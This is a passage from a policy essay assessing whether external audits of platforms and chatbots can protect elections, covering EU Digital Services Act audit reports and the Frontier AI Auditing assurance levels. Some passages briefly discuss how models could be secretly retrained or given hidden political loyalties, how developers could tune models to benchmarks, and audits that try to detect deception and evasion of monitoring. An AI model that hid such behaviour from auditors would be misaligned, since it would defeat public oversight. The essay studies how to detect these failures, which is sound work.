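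That figure determines how much testing the auditor needs. If a breach would mean that at least 5 percent of moderation decisions were wrong, a random sample of 41 decisions would have just over a 12 percent chance of containing no errors. EY's usual sample of 25 would have a 28 percent chance, which raises the audit risk to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.28, or about 11 percent. The auditor would need a sample of 207 decisions to detect a 1 percent error rate as reliably as a sample of 41 detects a 5 percent rate.

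The first two numbers are hard to justify for elections. Auditors of company accounts can draw on decades of errors found in similar accounts, but nobody has a comparable record of electoral harm caused by feeds or chatbots. An auditor who put inherent risk at 0.4 instead of 0.8 could accept a detection risk of 25 percent and check only 28 decisions, and nobody could prove the estimate wrong. The risk also changes during the year, because people who organise manipulation choose which country to target and in which week.

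The three risks can also share a cause. If a company counts only the false posts that users report, its controls miss the rest. An auditor who samples from those reports will miss them too, however large the sample.

In its audit of X, BDO rated each risk high, medium or low instead of using numbers. Under the formula, detection risk has to be lowest where inherent and control risk are highest, but BDO's ratings were roughly the reverse. It rated detection risk medium for three duties with high inherent and control risk, including the duty to send moderation decisions to a public EU database. It rated detection risk low only for duties whose other risks were low or medium. BDO may have been describing how hard an error would be to spot rather than setting a target for its tests, but a reader cannot tell.

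### What the first auditors did

Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round, published in late 2024. Most conclusions on systemic risk were positive or positive with comments. The main exceptions were the negative conclusions about X and the conclusions that auditors withheld during investigations.

The improvements auditors suggested mostly concerned paperwork. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

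Holznagel, who read most of the reports for the DSA Observatory, found that auditors often avoided deciding what the law required. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the Act's wording as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. The report shows that Meta allows itself 72 hours to handle a complaint "without undue delay", but not whether EY thought 72 hours was acceptable. Holznagel argues that a company's benchmarks can be used to measure compliance but cannot settle what the law means, because the auditor would then be checking compliance with the company's interpretation of the law.

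The rules base audit criteria on the company's benchmarks, but EY could at least have said in its comments whether it considered 72 hours too long.

Holznagel also found that EY did little testing. EY "inspected a submission" to check that Facebook confirms reports of illegal content, and saw that a receipt arrived. The audit report does not show whether EY tried different forms or kinds of user. Facebook must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaign groups had complained that it did not keep users' choice of this feed. EY did not mention the problem, although anyone who used the app for a few days could have noticed it.

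Under the rules, auditors must always test a company's internal controls, but they have to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. Holznagel argues that the published evidence about recommender systems is enough to give any auditor reasonable doubts.

When auditors examined systemic risk, they mostly reviewed procedures. EY inspected how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently did not calculate its own scores. An auditor could therefore confirm that YouTube had followed its method for scoring the risk from election falsehoods and still not know whether the score was right.

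Romania's annulled election shows what such a review can miss. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes how small-scale influencers on TikTok were paid to ask viewers about their ideal president while listing qualities associated with Călin Georgescu, and often did not disclose the payment. An auditor can easily confirm that TikTok has a button for labelling paid posts, but to find out whether it works, they would have to sample influencers' posts from the campaign and check how many paid ones carried the label.

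The most serious gap is the lack of assurance about the algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY said it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation or monitoring. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may favour certain results. Holznagel calls the statement "a white flag" and says these suspicions should have led to more investigation. He is right, at least for elections, where the main question about a feed is whether it favours certain results.

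#### Different tests for the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It looked at how auditors checked whether users could control their feeds and whether advertisers could target people using sensitive data, which includes political opinions.

| Service and auditor | Check on control of the feed | Check on sensitive data in advertising |
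|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Confirmed that advertisers could not select such data |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Noted who was contractually responsible for the data |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked all year | Confirmed that the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

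None of the advertising checks would reveal an algorithm that guesses someone's politics from the videos they watch. A feed setting that did nothing would pass EY's check on Facebook. Checking that a platform explains its recommendations would likewise pass explanations that were false. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

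TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted that the evidence was insufficient, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on claims that were no easier to verify. The difference may only reflect KPMG's greater candor, not worse controls at TikTok. Solarova and colleagues had only the public reports, and EY may have tested more than it described in them. They recommend adding sock-puppet tests that run for weeks, because a single day's results are weak evidence about software that keeps changing.

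#### Checks on published figures

Platforms must publish figures on their moderation, and the auditor must check them for material errors. Zornetta's review of the 19 reports includes two examples. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the company's internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. EY found that in 14 percent of cases YouTube missed its own four-day target for sending moderation decisions to the EU database.

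But FTI, X's first auditor, found that X fully complied with the duty to submit decisions to that database. X had reported 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms, while the database contained no X decisions marked as automated. FTI could have found the discrepancy by comparing two public sources.

The language figures matter most for elections. Platforms must publish how accurate their moderation is in each official EU language, but Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube did not fully do so. X refused to discuss its moderators' qualifications and language skills with FTI in a live conversation. Without this information, an auditor cannot tell whether a false claim in Hungarian gets the same scrutiny as one in English.

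### The auditors' defence

Auditors can fairly say they were judging new duties with no settled standards. Albert criticises the results but accepts that auditors had to choose between making subjective judgements and avoiding judgement where possible. The EU's own report on systemic risks gave them little help. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, regulators stressed that they were only summarising what companies and outside groups had said publicly.

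Auditors must also reach a high level of confidence, known as reasonable assurance. Zornetta explains that this means stating that the information is materially correct, whereas limited assurance means stating only that they found no sign of a material error. Auditors have rarely given reasonable assurance on anything as hard to measure as a company's handling of social risks. Some commentators on the draft rules wanted the Commission to require only limited assurance. That might have produced more candid reports, but a company could then have advertised that its auditor had found nothing wrong after very little testing.

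Finally, auditors fear being held liable for their conclusions. In its report, BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone except X, as far as the law allows.

This defence is convincing for open-ended questions, such as how much hostility in a feed is too much, but it does not explain why an auditor would not check whether a setting works. FTI worked under the same rules and applied readability tests to X's terms of service, stating the benchmark it used. The lack of official standards is also a weaker excuse for elections, because the Commission published election guidelines in 2024. In its risk analysis the following year, BDO entered "Not Identified" on the line for guidance from the Commission.

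### The second round and the 2026 reports

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round. It found that 79 percent of conclusions on individual duties were positive, up from 72 percent a year earlier, while negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent. Yet 19 services still received a negative overall opinion, since one failed duty is enough for that. At a 6 percent failure rate, a service with 75 duties would fail four or five.

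X's auditor, BDO, reached no negative conclusion on any duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The rules reserve "negative" for services with at least one negative conclusion, so BDO seems to have used the wrong label.

KPMG has a stake in these results, since it also audits platforms under the Act. Its first-round figures also differ greatly from Zornetta's. KPMG counted negative overall opinions for 16 of the 19 services (84 percent), while Zornetta's table shows only eight with even one duty marked "not compliant". The most likely explanation is that the two sorted the auditors' wording differently, since some auditors had invented their own categories. Most second-round reports include a table of conclusions by duty, which should make such disagreements rarer.

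Conclusions on recommender systems improved too. KPMG found no negative conclusions in the second round, though platforms still did not explain well enough how they weight different signals. The duties on systemic risk drew some of the most comments, and auditors still gave no conclusion for several services. Although audit results improved, *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on elections in the companies' own risk assessments from the same round.

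The third round of audits began to appear in late November 2026, and some documents were still missing on 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir. They report that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which suggests that official guidance can provide the benchmarks auditors said they lacked. Their chart of 12 services covers those guidelines, age checks, generative AI and scams, but not elections. It is too early to say whether the new audits handle elections better than the old ones.

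Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that audits for 2025–2026 are the first to cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which includes commitments on political advertising and the integrity of services. This should help because the auditor has to measure the performance indicators agreed under the code and check that the company's data are accurate, which is much more specific than judging whether a company was diligent. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* adds that the Commission treats the code as a relevant benchmark for the duty to reduce systemic risks.

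But joining the code is voluntary, and auditors check only the commitments a company has accepted. The code covers Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search and TikTok. X left an earlier version of the code in 2023.

### After a negative opinion

A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The next year's auditor checks whether the company met its audit duties, including the duty to respond to recommendations. That check can be weak. For example, BDO gave X a favourable conclusion on its response to FTI's previous audit, although X had refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk.

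The Commission can use an audit to decide where to look, but it has to establish any breach itself. By January 2026 it had sent companies 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X.

Audit reports also arrive late. X's second audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, a period that included Romania's annulled election and Germany's parliamentary election. The report came out in late November 2025, a year after the Romanian vote and nine months after the German one, and it gave no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties. If a vote falls at the start of a 12-month audit cycle, the public may wait about 15 months for the report, including the three months allowed for publication. Risk assessments can also be late. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes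 that in November 2024 some platforms released only their 2023 assessments.

Under the European Commission's audit rules, some cases may need more than one audit a year. A short interim report after each national election would be a sensible use of this flexibility. It could contain the test results, which will not change, and leave the legal conclusions for the annual report. The auditor could also check the post-election report that the Commission would ask platforms for under its draft guidelines.

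### What a usable report would disclose

Albert notes that researchers who studied the first audits had trouble working out what the auditors did and what evidence they used. The audit rules already require auditors to justify their sample sizes and attach their test results, though the published versions may be redacted. When an audit covers an election, readers need more specific information than they have been getting.

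| What audit reports have offered | What readers need |
|---|---|
| The text of the law as the criterion | What the auditor would count as a failure |
| "Inspected" or "ascertained" | The number of items or accounts tested, with languages, dates and software versions |
| A detection risk of "medium" | The smallest failure the test would probably have caught |
| The company's own risk scores | The auditor's scores, and any electoral risks the company left out |
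| One label for the whole year | The dates of each breach and the elections they overlapped |
| Advice to improve documentation | A measurable target and a deadline |

An entry that meets these requirements can be short. An auditor might write that between 1 and 28 March it asked a chatbot 1,000 voting questions in each official language, with a limit of 1 percent for errors that could cause someone to lose their vote. It might then report three such errors in the majority language and 19 in the minority language, and therefore conclude that the company's safeguards were not effective for minority-language voters. The entry would reveal no trade secrets, and another team could repeat the test before the next election.

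## Whether meaningful external audit is achievable

People who disagree about external audits are often arguing about different claims. One is that an auditor could fully verify that a system does no political harm. A more modest claim is that an audit can reliably find some important harms. Whether the audits companies already undergo are useful is a separate question.

Full verification is not possible today, because nobody can try every input to a chatbot or rule out a well-hidden aim. Useful partial audits are possible, since small teams have already measured how often chatbots give voters wrong or outdated rules. The official EU audits have been only partly useful. FTI found that X had not properly assessed the risks of its feeds, but several other auditors declined to give any assurance about algorithms. Sceptics raise six main objections, most of which are much stronger against some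 of these claims than against others.

### No agreed standard of democratic harm

An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but nobody has written equivalent rules for a healthy public debate. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing any kind of AI, along with conflicts between the principles that auditors are supposed to apply. Elections make the problem worse, because the same feed can pass or fail depending on whether the auditor expects parties to get equal exposure or exposure in proportion to their votes.

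The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* suggests narrowing the problem by first settling the purpose of an audit. An auditor can check a system against a specific legal standard or a broad ethical goal, and readers need to know which. Elections provide many specific standards. People who disagree about whether a feed should promote moderate posts can still agree on when the polls close. For contested harms such as polarisation, the auditor can publish measurements and let others judge them. The objection therefore rules out certifying a platform as good for democracy, but auditors can still check the voting information it gives people.

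### Systems that nobody can fully explain

In February 2024, Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* quoted Nicola Morini Bianzino, global technology chief of EY, which later audited Facebook and YouTube. Morini Bianzino expected AI audits to resemble risk management at a bank more than a certifying mark, "because, honestly, I don't know technically how we would do that."

Verma and colleagues reply that auditors need a system they can examine independently, with logs, documentation and traceable data, but not a full explanation of it. Their example is the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict who will reoffend. ProPublica found racial bias by comparing the software's scores with what defendants later did. The software's maker answered that the scores were fair by a different measure, so the dispute was about which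 measure of fairness to use, not how the software worked internally.

This reply is convincing when an audit finds a fault. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 19 of 1,000 answers, the fault is real whether or not anyone can explain it. An audit that finds no fault is weaker evidence, because it shows only that failures are rarer than the test could detect. Verma and colleagues also describe a more ordinary obstacle, that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, but regulators can do something about this.

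### Products that change faster than audits

Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly to be safe. Within a year of its release, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to read and generate images. A standard written for the original product would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. If a company updates its chatbot every two months, a yearly audit covers about six versions, and voters will probably be using a newer one by the time they can read the report.

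Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent standards board that keeps revising audit methods. They also want auditors to examine both a company's products and how it builds and tests them. Examining the testing process would help in elections, because a finding that a company tests every new version on voting questions can remain valid after the next update, provided the company keeps doing so.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. For instance, an election auditor could withdraw a finding about a chatbot's accuracy on the day the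 company replaced the model.

A company that knows the questions used in continuous monitoring can tune its model to them. Manheim and colleagues point out that OpenAI had undisclosed access to many questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. An election monitor should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. A standards board would also need protection from the AI industry, because companies in other fields, including pharmaceuticals, have sometimes captured their regulators.

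### Skill and money

Deep audits need experts who are hard to hire. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give a rough first estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that governments also struggle to keep such experts. It puts the cost of the most thorough private audits at several million dollars a year for each company.

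Companies with hundreds of millions of users can afford external audits, so the shortage of people to do them is the harder problem. Companies may also hire the cheapest firm that can meet the formal requirements, a risk Senator John Hickenlooper described to Axios. He wanted a clear baseline for audits to prevent this.

Outside tests, which examine what voters see, cost much less. Comparing a chatbot's accuracy across six parties takes about 4,100 answers. If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, grading takes 410 hours, or about ten weeks of work for one person. A university can manage that, though it will need someone who knows the country's politics and electoral law more than it needs a machine learning engineer. Cost is therefore a strong objection mainly to audits that depend on inside access.

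### False comfort

A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes people less vigilant. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing" and cites the outside assessments of Google's privacy programme that American regulators required. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although court rulings in the same period suggested that Google had broken wiretapping law.

If 30 percent of platforms have a serious fault, and an audit catches only one in ten of those while passing every sound platform, about 28 percent of the platforms that pass will still have the fault. A pass is then almost no evidence of safety. An audit that caught eight in ten would cut that share to about 8 percent.

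Financial auditing has had problems with auditor independence for decades. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and the payments company Wirecard as failures of auditors who depended on a few large clients. It also describes an "expectations gap" between the public, which thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. But financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely examine very sensitive records under professional rules.

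An audit that criticizes a company can fail too, if nobody has to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that produced a report in July 2020, four months before the American presidential election. The auditors wrote that the company's choices "leave our election exposed to interference by the President and others". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund concludes that the auditors were independent but nothing obliged the company to change.

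Of the six objections, this is the most damaging to the EU's present audits. Scott and Jahangir note that the 2026 reports do not address whether companies keep users safe, though many readers will assume that is the purpose of an audit. The best remedy is for each report to state what the auditor could not have detected.

### Who decides what is fair

Governments can also use audits against their opponents. In the United States, this is also a constitutional concern. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not make platforms change how they curate posts to achieve a better ideological balance, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The same year, a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such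 as hate speech and disinformation. An American law requiring published audits of how a chatbot handles "disinformation" could meet the same challenge, though a law requiring tests of whether it gives correct polling dates would probably be easier to defend.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI. The order applies only to government purchases, but it shows how a neutrality rule can name one side's ideas as the bias to look for. A later president could keep the rule and name different ideas.

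Critics make a similar charge against European officials, calling the Digital Services Act a censorship law, but the fines so far do not support the charge. According to Scott, they total €870 million, 86 percent of it from two Chinese marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu. The rest is X's fine, which did not concern users' opinions. However, these fines do not show how a future Commission would use its powers.

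Auditors can make audits harder to abuse by publishing their criteria before a campaign and preferring tests that treat every party identically. Anyone can then rerun the test and expose a biased auditor. One reason *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for leaving most audits to private organisations is to keep power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. A determined government could still license only friendly auditors. Where the ruling party controls the regulator, voters would do better to trust universities and foreign monitors than an official audit.

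### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the most detailed case that deep audits are achievable. In such an audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders thoroughly check what a developer says about the safety and security of its AI, and they also judge the company's systems and practices by relevant standards. Both tasks rely on deep but secure access to non-public information. Several contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in audits becoming more common.

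The paper's four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the company provides | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, some internal documents | No evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
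| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial inside access, decision records, interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
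| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections without warning | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, the authors thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. From level 3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and the Digital Services Act does not require this.

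In an election, a level 1 audit could report how accurately a chatbot answered voting questions in March. A level 2 audit could also confirm that voters were using the model the auditor had tested. Supporting a claim that nobody had secretly retrained the model to favour a party would require at least level 3, or level 4 if the owner might try hard to hide such retraining. Even then, according to the paper, no method gives an absolute guarantee.

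#### Which political risks it covers

The paper covers four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Large-scale disinformation counts as misuse, and the level 1 methods include tests for manipulation. If an intruder planted a political loyalty in a model, that would fall under information security, which includes sabotage.

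None of the paper's categories explicitly mentions the concentration of political power. If an owner openly ordered a chatbot to favour one party, the case would be hard to categorise, because the behaviour would be intended and the owner would not be an outside attacker. Auditors might still catch this if the company had promised even-handedness and the auditors treated that promise as a safety claim. The paper's design does not cover gradual changes to society as a whole, although the paper does not oppose auditing them. It also does not cover feeds such as TikTok's, because the paper is about general-purpose AI.

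The levels are still useful for elections, because they indicate how far a conclusion can be trusted, whatever its subject. According to the paper, readers could accept its approach with a different list of risks.

### Public auditors, regulators and small teams

Stein and colleagues give governments a larger role. They studied nine audit systems, mostly American, and found that public bodies do more of the auditing when information is sensitive, checking is expensive, risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Aviation officials, for example, help to design audits, collect evidence and judge it, while private bodies check the security of radio devices. The researchers recommend that public bodies run the safety tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms do most other work under public supervision. They did not measure whether the audits in these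 industries work.

Regulators' technical staff already do some external auditing. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Euronews, September 2026) reported calls for a dedicated European body. Government inspectors also have the backing of the law. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervision works because the state can impose serious penalties, and that voluntary monitoring of AI companies lacks such penalties.

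The case for government inspectors is weaker for elections than for aircraft, because ministers have a personal interest in who wins. These inspectors seem best suited to narrow factual checks, such as whether the model outsiders tested is the one voters use. Judgements about how the model handles politics are safer with several independent groups.

Many small audits would spread auditing power widely and cover more languages, but they would also produce false alarms. If 20 teams independently test a chatbot that treats two parties alike, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will find a difference significant at the 5 percent level. That team's result would probably get the most press coverage. A shared protocol, which a standards board could maintain, would let other teams repeat the test before anyone accused the company. Small teams would also need continuous funding, because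 a chatbot can change between elections.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

American proposals for mandatory external testing mostly address catastrophic risks. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The response outside Anthropic was chilly (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but this could change when Democrats take control in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

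Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies, as long as it did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the government could not block a chatbot for sending 20,000 people to vote on the wrong day.

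The draft would also override some state AI laws. In his November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wrote instead that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He has since said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Mowshowitz opposes broad limits on state safety laws but sees room for federal rules to replace state rules on deepfakes and content labels, which are the ones most relevant to elections.

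Some states may act sooner:

- **Massachusetts.** The Senate passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, as Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains.
- **California.** Lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026)). The state's existing disclosure law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, but Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

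The EU already requires audits that cover elections, and it is now reviewing the law that requires them. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites comments until 22 January 2027 and lists several provisions for examination, including complaint systems and codes of conduct, but not audits. The list is not exhaustive, so auditors, researchers and election monitors can still raise them. The Commission aims to finish the review by November 2027, about two months before the first audit report on ChatGPT is due, so it will have to judge whether the rules suit chatbots before any auditor has reported on one.
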